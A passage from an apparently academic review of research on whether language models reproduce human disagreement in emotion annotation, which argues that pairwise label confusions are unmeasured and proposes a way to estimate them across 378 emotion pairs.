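None of these studies measures which labels a model confuses with each other. Ni and colleagues use only yes-or-no labels, so there is only one pair to confuse. Inoshita and colleagues report results for each of the 28 emotions but not for pairs of them, and the survey studies report distances between whole distributions. If annotators split evenly between annoyance and amusement, and a model splits evenly between annoyance and joy, the entropies match and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.5. The divergence would still be 0.5 if the model had chosen grief instead of joy.

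The closest work is *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025), which studies tasks where one text can have several labels. The models write the labels one at a time, and a label with a high probability at one step often fails to appear later, even when the model writes more labels. The second most probable label at the first step is therefore a poor guide to which labels the model will assign together. However, the paper studies labels that apply to the same text, which are different from labels that people confuse with each other.

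Researchers could already use the emotion data to test directly which pairs of emotions a model exaggerates or misses. They could estimate the true frequency of each of the 378 pairs by multiplying two different annotators' labels for the same comment and averaging the products, then compare these estimates with the same calculation on the model's responses.
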